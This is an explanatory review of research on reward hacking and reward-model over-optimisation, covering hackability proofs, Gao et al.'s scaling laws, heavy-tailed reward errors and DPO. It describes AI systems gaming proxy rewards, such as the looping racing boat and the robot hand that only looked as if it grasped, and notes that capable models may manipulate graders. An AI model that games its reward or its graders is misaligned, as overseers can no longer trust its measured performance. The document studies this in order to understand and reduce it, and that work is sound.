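# Does alignment survive scaling when the objective or the model is inconsistent? Evidence from studies of reward over-optimisation

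## The argument and the terms it needs

Developers shape much of the behaviour of modern AI systems by training them to earn a high score. The system produces an answer or takes an action, a program or a second model rates the result, and the training algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. Researchers call the rating a reward. They call the model being trained the policy, because mathematically it is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible responses. Nobody knows how to write "be truthful" or "be useful" as a formula, so developers optimise a substitute, called the proxy reward. The true reward is what the designers want. Experimenters cannot observe it directly, so they measure a stand-in that they trust more than the proxy. Researchers call this stand-in the gold reward when it comes from a large scoring model.

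Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward without achieving the intended aim. In one well-known case, a boat in a racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) connects such cases to Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, some universities turned away their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings. The paper traces the law to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy, and later writers split it into four mechanisms.

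The proxy reward and the true reward often rise together early in training. Over-optimisation is the later stage, when raising the proxy further lowers the true reward. Some researchers suspect that over-optimisation gets worse with scale, and that it is worse in systems whose parts are inconsistent with each other.

### The argument in steps

1. Training leaves a system with a patchwork of rules, rewards and learned habits. The patchwork matches the designers' intent in the cases where someone has tested it.
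2. More capability, or more optimisation, brings the system to cases nobody tested. In some of them the parts conflict, and in others no part applies.
3. In those cases the outcome follows whichever part is easiest to satisfy.
4. So alignment observed at small scale need not persist at large scale.

*Robustness to Scale*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, gives a short example. Designers reward an AI for one thing and add restrictions so that the best way of doing it has a side effect they like. A more capable version finds a way around the restrictions, and the side effect disappears. As a check, the essay suggests imagining that the system really did maximise its objective and working out what would follow.

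Steps 1 and 2 are close to truisms. The argument depends mainly on step 3, which is better supported in some settings than in others. There is reason to believe it during training, because the algorithm shifts probability towards whatever raises the total score fastest, and so tends to start by exploiting the parts of the score that are easiest to raise. No such algorithm is acting on a finished model with conflicting habits, and the model might just as well resolve a conflict in the way its designers would have chosen.

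Another essay, *Value systematization*, gives a different account of what happens to a patchwork of values. Early in training, a system may come to value obedience, honesty, curiosity and appearing trustworthy. The essay predicts broadly acceptable behaviour at this stage, because extreme misbehaviour would conflict with many of these values at once. The danger comes later, if the system simplifies its values into a more coherent set. Obedience and appearing trustworthy, for example, might both become special cases of "getting high reward". On this account, the patchwork is protective while it lasts, so evidence that larger models behave more consistently would offer little reassurance on its own.

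The main objection comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* answers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current methods produce a complex tangle of strange drives, that a world shaped by those drives would be worthless to humans, and that a superintelligent system could bring such a world about. Carlsmith grants that optimising slightly wrong long-term goals extremely hard leads to terrible outcomes. But he argues that designers can aim for a system that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to go rogue, and that such a system only has to behave safely on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. Image classifiers, for example, fail on doctored pictures that would fool no human, but they are still reliable enough for real use outside their training data. Carlsmith also concedes that strange drives make behaviour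 in new cases harder to predict.

The disagreement is largely about two quantities: how much optimisation pressure acts on the flawed part of the objective, and how well good behaviour carries over from tested cases to new ones. Experiments can measure both, at least at small scale.

### How training raises a score

Most of the experiments use a handful of methods, the oldest of which for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides it into three steps: training a model to follow instructions, collecting human preferences and fitting a reward model to them, and optimising the instruction-following model against the reward model. The reward model learns from comparisons. For example, a rater sees two answers to "How do I descale a kettle?" and picks the second. After thousands of such choices, the reward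 model gives higher scores to the kind of answer raters prefer. The standard Bradley–Terry formula sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the answers' scores. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if A leads by 2 points, it has about an 88% chance.

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use such a score, and it does not change the policy. The policy generates n answers about the kettle, say 16, and the user sees the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n selects more strongly for whatever the reward model scores highly.

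Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, usually with a penalty that keeps it near its starting point. The quantity to maximise is

average proxy reward − β × KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the trained policy, of the log of the ratio between their new and old probabilities; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. Suppose β is 0.1, and an answer scores 3 but its log-probability has risen by 10 nats. After the penalty it counts as 2. The penalty bites hardest when the trained policy favours text that the starting policy considered very unlikely. Lambert lists what can come out when optimisation runs off the rails: repeated text, sudden changes of language, readable mathematical reasoning with wildly wrong answers.

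GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt. Older methods train a second network, the critic, to estimate how good a response ought to be. GRPO drops the critic, which is typically as large as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Instead, it takes a response's reward, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the group's standard deviation. If one of four attempts at a maths problem earns 1 and the rest earn 0, the success gets about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. When all four succeed or all four fail, every value is zero and, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, only the KL term still changes the model. Because of the division, rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 produce exactly the same values as 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a meaningless difference in a flawed proxy's scores can affect the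 model as much as a real success.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues turned the informal idea of a bad proxy into a definition. Write J₁(π) for the average true reward that a policy π collects and J₂(π) for its average proxy reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy and a true reward form a hackable pair if some change of policy (here from π′ to π) raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such change exists, the pair is unhackable, and optimising the proxy can never lower the true reward.

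Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot can only clean each room or leave it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. A proxy that rewards every room can still be hackable if its weights are wrong. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the proxy gives 1 for each, the robot will prefer cleaning the attic and bedroom (true value 2.5) to cleaning the kitchen alone (true value 3).

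Almost no pairs of rewards are unhackable once policies may act at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, a pair is unhackable only if one reward is constant or the two rank every policy identically. The proof is short if policies may begin by tossing a weighted coin to choose between the best available policy and the worst. For any other policy, one weighting of the coin matches its true reward and one matches its proxy reward. If these weightings differ, a weighting halfway between them beats the policy on one reward and loses on the other, so the pair is hackable. In an unhackable pair where neither reward is constant, the two weightings must therefore be equal for every policy, which means the rewards give the same ranking.

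Practically every real proxy is therefore hackable, whether it is one score or twenty. The theorem gives no reason to think a fragmented objective worse than a unified one. Nor does it predict how much damage to expect: Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and they call their own definition arguably too strict. It also counts harmless cases, where some elaborate behaviour would score low on the proxy and high on the true reward but training would never stumble on it. (A robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change on the way.)

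*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a later definition of reward hacking, based on comparison with a base policy such as typical human driving. A proxy is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, though the two rewards may diverge without limit in situations the base policy seldom reaches. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy does. This is close to steps 1 and 2 of the argument, with "tested" replaced by "common under the base policy".

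### What can be inconsistent

The word "inconsistent" covers at least three conditions, and they need not occur together.

The objective can be fragmented, meaning that it consists of several separate signals that an aggregation rule combines into one number or a program checks one by one. Written rules are a familiar example. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly on a long statement of intended values, and Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge in *Claude's Constitution* that the text will probably be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory" in places. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such places by generating more than 300,000 requests that set two reasonable values against each other. One request was for a punchy paragraph promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely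 save 50%, with no caveats. The answers from twelve models diverged substantially on more than 70,000 of the requests.

The team then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own published specification. All five failed to meet it together on 1.1% of a random sample of the requests, and on 5.1% of the requests where the models disagreed strongly with one another. The team read those cases and found direct conflicts between principles. Because the requests were built to force a conflict, the percentages don't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The results do show that the gaps assumed in step 2 exist and that a search can find them. The study did not vary training pressure, so it does not test step 3.

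Labels can be inconsistent too, when the judgements used in training contradict one another through noise or real disagreement. Contradictory principles are one cause, because they give annotators and training algorithms wide discretion over which answer ranks higher (*Mind the Gap*, 2026). Zhang and colleagues gave three leading AI models the full OpenAI specification and asked whether particular answers complied. Any two of the models agreed only about 70% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. Developers use models like these to produce training labels, so the disagreement can pass into the reward. It is hard to see there because the Bradley–Terry formula converts a 70 to 30 split among raters into a lead of about 0.85 points, the same lead it would assign if every rater had found one answer slightly better.

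Finally, the model can be inconsistent. Its behaviour on the same task may vary between runs, which researchers measure by separating bias (the error that repeats) from variance (the error that changes). Its preferences may also conflict, as when a model states one priority when asked but acts on another. *Mind the Gap* studies how the method of questioning affects this mismatch. A model can be erratic even when its objective is consistent, and contradictory rules can still produce a model that breaks the same rule every time.

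### What can be scaled

"Scale" is just as ambiguous, because it can refer to optimisation pressure, the policy or the reward model. Optimisation pressure grows when developers train the same policy for more steps, let it drift further in KL divergence, or draw more samples in best-of-n. The policy grows when it has more parameters or more general ability. The reward model can also grow, along with the number of comparisons used to train it. There is no reason to expect these changes to have the same effect, since a better reward model should be harder to exploit. *Robustness to Scale* adds that the balance between a system's parts can matter more than their size. For example, if one component proposes plans and another checks them for faults, strengthening only the proposer yields plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses.

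Writers often cite evidence about one pairing of inconsistency and scale to support claims about another. In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) objects that people argue about scale from isolated findings "as if alignment were one property". On reward hacking alone, the studies Canale collects report that more capable agents often exploit wrong rewards, that larger reward models give better results, and that policy size makes little difference. Canale's own measurements on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters also vary by problem. The compute needed to correct false answers stayed roughly flat as the number of parameters N grew (N^−0.05), while the compute needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew roughly with the square root of N (N^0.48).

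*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), shows how easily a paper can substitute evidence about optimisation pressure for evidence about model size. It aims to explain why "reward hacking gets worse as models get smarter", and it bases its claims of instability "under scale" on measured laws of over-optimisation. Those laws describe how the gap between proxy and true reward widens as optimisation gets stronger. They do not establish that a larger policy would do worse under equal pressure. The survey does include other evidence on size, chiefly that larger models flatter users more, but flattery is only one of many failures.

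The evidence bears on three separate questions, and each experiment can answer some of them. The first is whether more optimisation pressure does harm when the models are fixed. The second is whether a larger or more capable model does better or worse under comparable pressure. The third is whether either answer changes with the structure of the objective, which may be a single score, a sum of rewards, a checklist, a set of tests, or rules with or without reasons. Only a comparison between objectives with different structures can answer the third question, and the claim about fragmented systems depends on that answer.

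## The 2022 experiment that measured over-optimisation of a reward model

Researchers had often seen language models get worse when developers optimised them too hard against a learned reward. They rarely measured the effect carefully, because each measurement needs many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the need for these judgements by using a large reward model in place of humans. Many later studies use their set-up, their formulas, or both.

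### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in was a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, the OpenAI project that trained GPT-3 to follow instructions. Its score served as the gold reward. To produce training data, a policy wrote two responses to the same prompt, and the team marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 comparisons this way, held out 10% for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (They also tried two smaller proxies, but left them out because they did hardly better than chance.)

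The policies were GPT-3 models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, already trained on human demonstrations. The team optimised them against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm that keeps each update small. They tracked the gold score but did not use it to guide the optimisation. They shifted the scores so that the initial policy averages 0, and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the initial policy's average.

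One of the experiment's prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy and n = 10, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which has a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it returned a sentence about tornadoes, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. With n = 30,000, it returned a definition of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Results for single prompts are this erratic, and the smooth curves appear only after averaging over many prompts. The gold model also scored the pothole definition higher than "A sponge", so its score is an imperfect measure of what people want.

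### The two formulas

Gao and colleagues describe gold reward as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n they calculate the divergence from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

In best-of-n sampling, choosing the best of 16 samples gives a KL divergence of 1.8 nats from the initial policy. Choosing from 1,000 samples gives about 6 nats, and choosing from 60,000 gives about 10. Beyond the first few samples, each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

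The formulas that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gold reward. The coefficients α and β come from fitting the curve to data, and they take different values for the two methods and for different proxies. (This β has nothing to do with the β that sets the strength of a KL penalty.) Roughly, α measures how much gold reward the policy gains per unit of distance, and β measures how quickly those gains wear away as the distance grows.

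Gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is where log d = α/β − 1, and its height is β times that value of d. Gold reward keeps falling beyond the peak and returns to its starting level at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

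Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n (illustrative numbers). Gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. By d = 5 it is back to zero, and the user would do just as well with the first answer the model wrote. If a better proxy halves β to 0.1, the peak moves to d = 5 and the maximum gold reward doubles to 2.5.

Raising d from 2.5 to 5 increases the number of answers best-of-n must draw for each prompt from about 1,400 to roughly 200 billion. With a good enough reward model, best-of-n therefore becomes impractical long before it over-optimises. Reinforcement learning doesn't have this limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Without a penalty, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

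Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is a poor way to compare the amount of optimisation between methods, although it works well within one. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and its gold reward started to fall at a higher KL. When the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning peaked somewhat higher.

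A formula with two adjustable coefficients can fit many hump-shaped curves, so a good fit is weak evidence for it, and a successful prediction is stronger evidence. The team chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The curve fitted to the earlier data extrapolated well, though this extended d only modestly, from about 2.4 to 3.2. The reinforcement learning formula also extrapolated from the early part of the runs to the later part, but this is a weaker test because the team had chosen the formula after seeing the whole curve. The formula's slope also becomes infinite as d approaches zero, where the team thinks it probably fails. They tried a version using log(1 + d), which avoids this problem, but it extrapolated substantially worse.

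The formulas summarise data, and Gao and colleagues did not derive them from a theory. They also did not find a satisfactory formula for the proxy score, which rises almost linearly with d.

### Larger proxies, more data, larger policies

With the 1.2-billion-parameter policy and 90,000 comparisons throughout, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, for both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every proxy size. The gold reward therefore peaked later and higher with a larger proxy, and the trend was regular enough to predict the peak's height from the proxy's parameter count.

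More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) later tried to find one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*.

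The result on policy size matters most for the claim that alignment fails to survive scaling. The larger, more capable policy did not exploit the proxy's flaws sooner, although Gao and colleagues had expected roughly the opposite. The 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold reward. The results were similar whether the proxy had 12 million parameters or 3 billion. The larger policy also drifted more slowly, with a lower KL divergence after the same number of training steps.

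"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" offers a hypothesis for why policy size made so little difference. If reinforcement learning mostly reweights responses that the initial policy could already write, then a larger policy starts with better responses but puts no more optimisation pressure on the reward model. The paper did not test this hypothesis, and results from only two policy sizes are weak evidence for a trend.

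Later work supports part of the finding. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 9, 32 and 200 billion parameters against a reward model of fixed size, and the larger policies again gained less. They evaluated the policies on benchmarks, mainly in mathematics, science and programming, so they did not measure a gap between proxy and gold reward that could be compared with the 2022 result. Benchmark scores plateaued while training reward kept rising, which is milder than the fall in the 2022 curves.

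A newer experiment complicates these findings. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using a language model to judge which of two stories was better. The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and the judges 0.6 to 14 billion. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, supplied the gold ratings. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, and others reasoned in writing first.

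To test the effect of policy size, Raychev and colleagues kept the judge at 4 billion parameters and varied only the policy. With the verdict-only judge, larger policies did better. With the reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, at about step 130, and then declined. The 4-billion policy peaked around step 320, and the two smallest were still near their best when the recorded runs ended at around step 460. This looks like the pattern that Gao and colleagues had expected but did not find. The comparison is uncertain because Raychev and colleagues count training steps, not KL divergence, and a larger policy may have moved further with each step. They also say that the curves do not identify a mechanism. Still, it would be unwise to treat Gao and colleagues' finding that policy size makes no difference as a general law, since it held for two sizes of GPT-3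 and may depend on the kind of judge.

The same experiment casts doubt on the common assumption that a more accurate reward model is safer to optimise. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimisation. In the newer study, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges at every size, as measured on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet policies trained against the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. The gold judge was also verdict-only, which may have favoured these policies, and a check with another judge was inconclusive. Even the successful runs produced odd output. In one, 94% of the stories at the peak opened with the same line.

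### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues turned off the usual KL penalty for their main runs and tested it separately, with a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made the policy settle at a smaller distance from its starting point, but gold reward depended only on that distance, so a penalised policy scored no better than an unpenalised one that had moved equally far. Stopping training early would have had the same effect as the penalty.

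At the same KL divergence, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy reward but no measurably higher gold reward, so the proxy overestimated their quality by more. The authors warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO also limits how far the policy moves at each update, which acts as an implicit penalty even when the explicit one is zero.

If the penalty amounts to early stopping, it only helps a developer who knows roughly where to stop. Too weak a penalty lets the policy run past the peak, and too strong a penalty gives up possible improvement. The stories experiment shows the second problem. When Raychev and colleagues weakened the equivalent setting from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 on a scale like the one used for chess players. An ordinary training run has no gold curve, so the developer has to guess.

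### Why the curve turns down

An imperfect proxy does not necessarily produce a peak. Separating the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law helps explain when it does. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts them into four variants.

Regressional Goodhart is the winner's curse. Choosing the response with the highest proxy reward selects partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Let the gold reward be X and the proxy be X + Z, where Z is independent noise, both are normally distributed and both average zero. The expected gold reward of a response with proxy score c is then

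c × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 4 on the proxy is worth 2 on average, and one that scores 3 is worth 1.5. The higher-scoring response is therefore still the better choice on average. Noise of this kind makes the curve less steep but never makes it slope downwards.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the earlier relationship between proxy and goal holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after the extra words have stopped helping. This variant can make the true reward fall as optimisation continues.

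Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose informative answers are both better and longer. Length then predicts quality, but padding an answer makes it longer without making it more informative. The authors say causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart in this experiment.

Adversarial Goodhart needs a second agent that exploits the measure for its own goals. The usual example is a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras for the reward.

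Gao and colleagues use these variants of Goodhart's law to interpret α and β. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and they interpret the difference between its slope and α as the regressional loss. They attribute β mainly to extremal Goodhart, because well-behaved noise cannot explain the fall in gold reward. On this reading, β shrinks as the proxy reward model grows because larger models stay accurate further from their training data.

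The reading is plausible, but it remains an interpretation because the experiment did not vary noise and unfamiliar territory separately. It also fits awkwardly with a common expectation about extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes extremal Goodhart as a sharp change in behaviour as a system is scaled up, which makes it harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart. The 2022 curves, however, bend gently, and the team predicted one of them in advance. Averaging may explain part of the difference. On the riddle, the gold score jumped when the answer changed from a sponge to a tornado, and combining thousands of such jumps at different points could produce a smooth, predictable curve even though the individual failures are unpredictable.

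The division into α and β does have a practical consequence. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds, and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the total for reinforcement learning is

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the run into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold reward. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold reward from a single run returns to zero at about d = 7.4, while four rounds covering the same distance would end at about 5.1. Fresh reward models correct the losses that arise when the policy writes unfamiliar responses, because each new model is trained on the kind of response the policy now writes. They don't reduce the losses in α. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but did not test it experimentally,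 and the formula must break down when the rounds become very short.

### When the errors have heavy tails

In the 2022 experiment, the KL penalty was at worst a clumsy way of stopping early. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can fail much more badly, depending on how often the proxy makes enormous errors.

The proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error. The error is light-tailed if the probability of an error larger than t shrinks at least as fast as some exponential in t, as it does for a normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if the probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Stock market returns, for example, occasionally move far more than a normal distribution would allow. When heavy-tailed errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy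 reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but a true reward no better than the starting policy's.

A policy can raise its average proxy reward while staying close to the starting policy if the reward model overrates a very small share of its responses by a huge amount. Suppose that under the starting policy an error larger than t has probability 1/t³. A new policy behaves in the same way, except that 1% of its responses have an error of at least 1,000. The average proxy reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.15 nats. If instead one response in 100,000 has an error of at least a million, the average still rises by at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats. If the probability of an error larger than t were e^−t, both policies would have a divergence of about 10 nats, and the KL penalty would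 limit this exploit.

In the heavy-tailed case, nearly every response is the same as before, so the true reward hardly changes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimising a measure is merely useless for the goal or harmful to it.

Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, not that training will find them. They think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow in practice, and they point out that a bounded reward rules the problem out. Bounds have a drawback where large outcomes matter, because capping a trading system's rewards, for example, removes its incentive to avoid ruinous losses beyond the cap. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes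 replacing the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence. This raises the ratio of new to old probabilities to a power before averaging, so a rare but drastic change incurs a large penalty. With a power of 2, the penalty for the one-in-100,000 exploit above would be about 18 nats. In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, proxy and gold reward agreed better than under a KL penalty.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, for heavy tails. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for token sequences with unusually high reward. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. The search found high-scoring sequences, but they were so improbable that using the best of them in 1% of responses would have required 13 nats of KL divergence for a gain of about 0.03 in reward. This is reassuring but not conclusive,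 because no search can cover every possible text.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then loosening the penalty raises the true reward indefinitely. Gao and colleagues instead saw it fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality. For example, a reward model might judge very good and very bad answers perfectly but make large errors in both directions on middling ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, but nearly all the highest-scoring answers would be middling ones that it had overrated. The result of loosening the penalty therefore depends as much on which responses the reward model gets wrong as on the tails of its errors. Kwa and colleagues do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed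 errors and the open ones do not.

### A single reward, consistently labelled

Using a synthetic judge probably makes over-optimisation look milder than it is. The gold model and its proxies were all versions of GPT-3, and the proxies were trained on the gold model's choices. If both score confident nonsense too highly, a policy that produces it will look fine on both scores. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend, and give the example of a robot hand that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball. In ordinary training, that mismatch adds to the over-optimisation that the curves show.

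The policies were also too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, so the curves don't include adversarial Goodhart effects. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns that its laws may break down once models can do this. A smooth trend among GPT-3 models is weak evidence about today's far more capable systems, which can reason about how a grader works.

The experiment's main limitation for the question of fragmentation is that it used only one reward model, which produced a single score. The labels were also consistent, because the response with the higher gold score always won. The team had tried drawing labels at random in proportion to the gold model's confidence, which would have introduced some contradictions, but dropped this method after it gave noisier results. Over-optimisation appeared even with a single score and consistent labels, so extra pressure can do harm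 when the objective is neither fragmented nor inconsistent. Testing whether fragmentation makes the harm greater or smaller would require comparing, say, a single reward model with an ensemble (several reward models whose scores a developer combines) under equal pressure.

A defender of the fragmentation argument might reply that the single score was itself fragmented, because a reward model combines learned cues such as length, tone and vocabulary, and the policy exploits whichever cue is easiest to satisfy. That is a fair description of extremal Goodhart, and it matches the step in the argument where the outcome follows the part that is easiest to satisfy. But by that standard every learned reward is fragmented, and the argument gives no reason to expect a checklist or a sum of rewards to do worse than a single score.

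## Two later scaling laws: training directly on preferences, and the amount of preference data

In the 2022 experiment, a separate reward model scored every response, and the researchers found no simple formula for the effect of preference data. Later work took up both points. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether over-optimisation goes away when developers train directly on preference comparisons. Aouad and colleagues asked how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support, and repeated their test with a third of the labels flipped.

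### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of responses, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. It starts from the usual objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence. The policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting policy and r(y) is the reward of response y. High-reward responses gain probability, and they gain more when β is small. Rearranging the formula gives the reward for which any particular policy would be the best one:

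r(y) = β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + a constant shared by all responses to the prompt.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels. A developer can substitute this expression for the reward model's scores and train the policy directly to predict the raters' choices. Suppose β is 0.1, the log-probability of the preferred answer has risen by 5 nats, and that of the rejected answer has fallen by 5. The implied scores are +0.5 and −0.5, which give a 73% predicted chance that a rater picks the preferred answer. With β at 0.01, the same shift gives only 52%, and the shift must be ten times as large to reach 73%. A smaller β thus allows a larger KL divergence, as it does in reinforcement learning.

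The log-ratio is still a proxy, because it is a score fitted to a limited number of comparisons, and it can be badly wrong about responses that no rater saw. But unlike reinforcement learning, DPO never scores newly written responses, so it was not obvious that it would over-optimise.

Rafailov and colleagues trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different losses to the same log-ratios, and tried seven values of β. Instead of the gold reward, they used GPT-4 to compare the policies' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the policy's summary.

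All three methods over-optimised, with win rates rising and then falling as the KL budget grew. When β allowed a lot of drift, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs reached their best win rate after the first 25% of the data, then got worse while the KL divergence kept climbing. The decline began during the first pass through the data, so repeated passes cannot explain it.

The 2022 formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. However, a quadratic in d, which is essentially the 2022 formula for best-of-n, did about as well. The evidence that win rates rise and then fall is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular equation.

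The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately. At the same β, it drifted to a much higher KL divergence than the larger models and reached lower win rates. The 6.9-billion model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. If alignment generally failed with scale, we would expect the opposite. But the result can't be cleanly attributed to policy size, because under DPO the policy is its own reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger proxy, and Gao and colleagues had already found that larger proxies are more robust to over-optimisation.

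The study also has some evidence on which flaws a policy exploits first. Rafailov and colleagues measured how well length alone predicted a response's implied reward. Length was a much better predictor for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones, and a better predictor when the KL budget was tight. They hypothesise that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest feature that fits the labels. This supports the step in the argument that the outcome follows whichever part is easiest to satisfy, except that here the tendency shrank as the models grew. Correcting for length did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so length was not the only feature involved.

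A developer could not have spotted the decline from the training statistics. Among models of the same size, win rate had no clear relationship with the training loss or with how accurately the implied reward predicted raters' choices.

### Responses that nobody compared

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to the responses missing from the data. The loss depends on the policy only through the relative probabilities of the two responses in each pair. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting policy is equally likely to produce each. One rater prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. The loss is lowest when A and B are equally likely. This is true of a policy that produces each of them half the time, but also of one that almost always produces C and gives A and B the same small probability.

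C would be just as unconstrained without the contradictory labels. If both raters had preferred A, the loss would raise A's probability relative to B's and still put no limit on C's. Rafailov and colleagues saw this in a toy experiment with a single, uncontradicted preference, where all three methods moved a good deal of probability to sequences outside the data.

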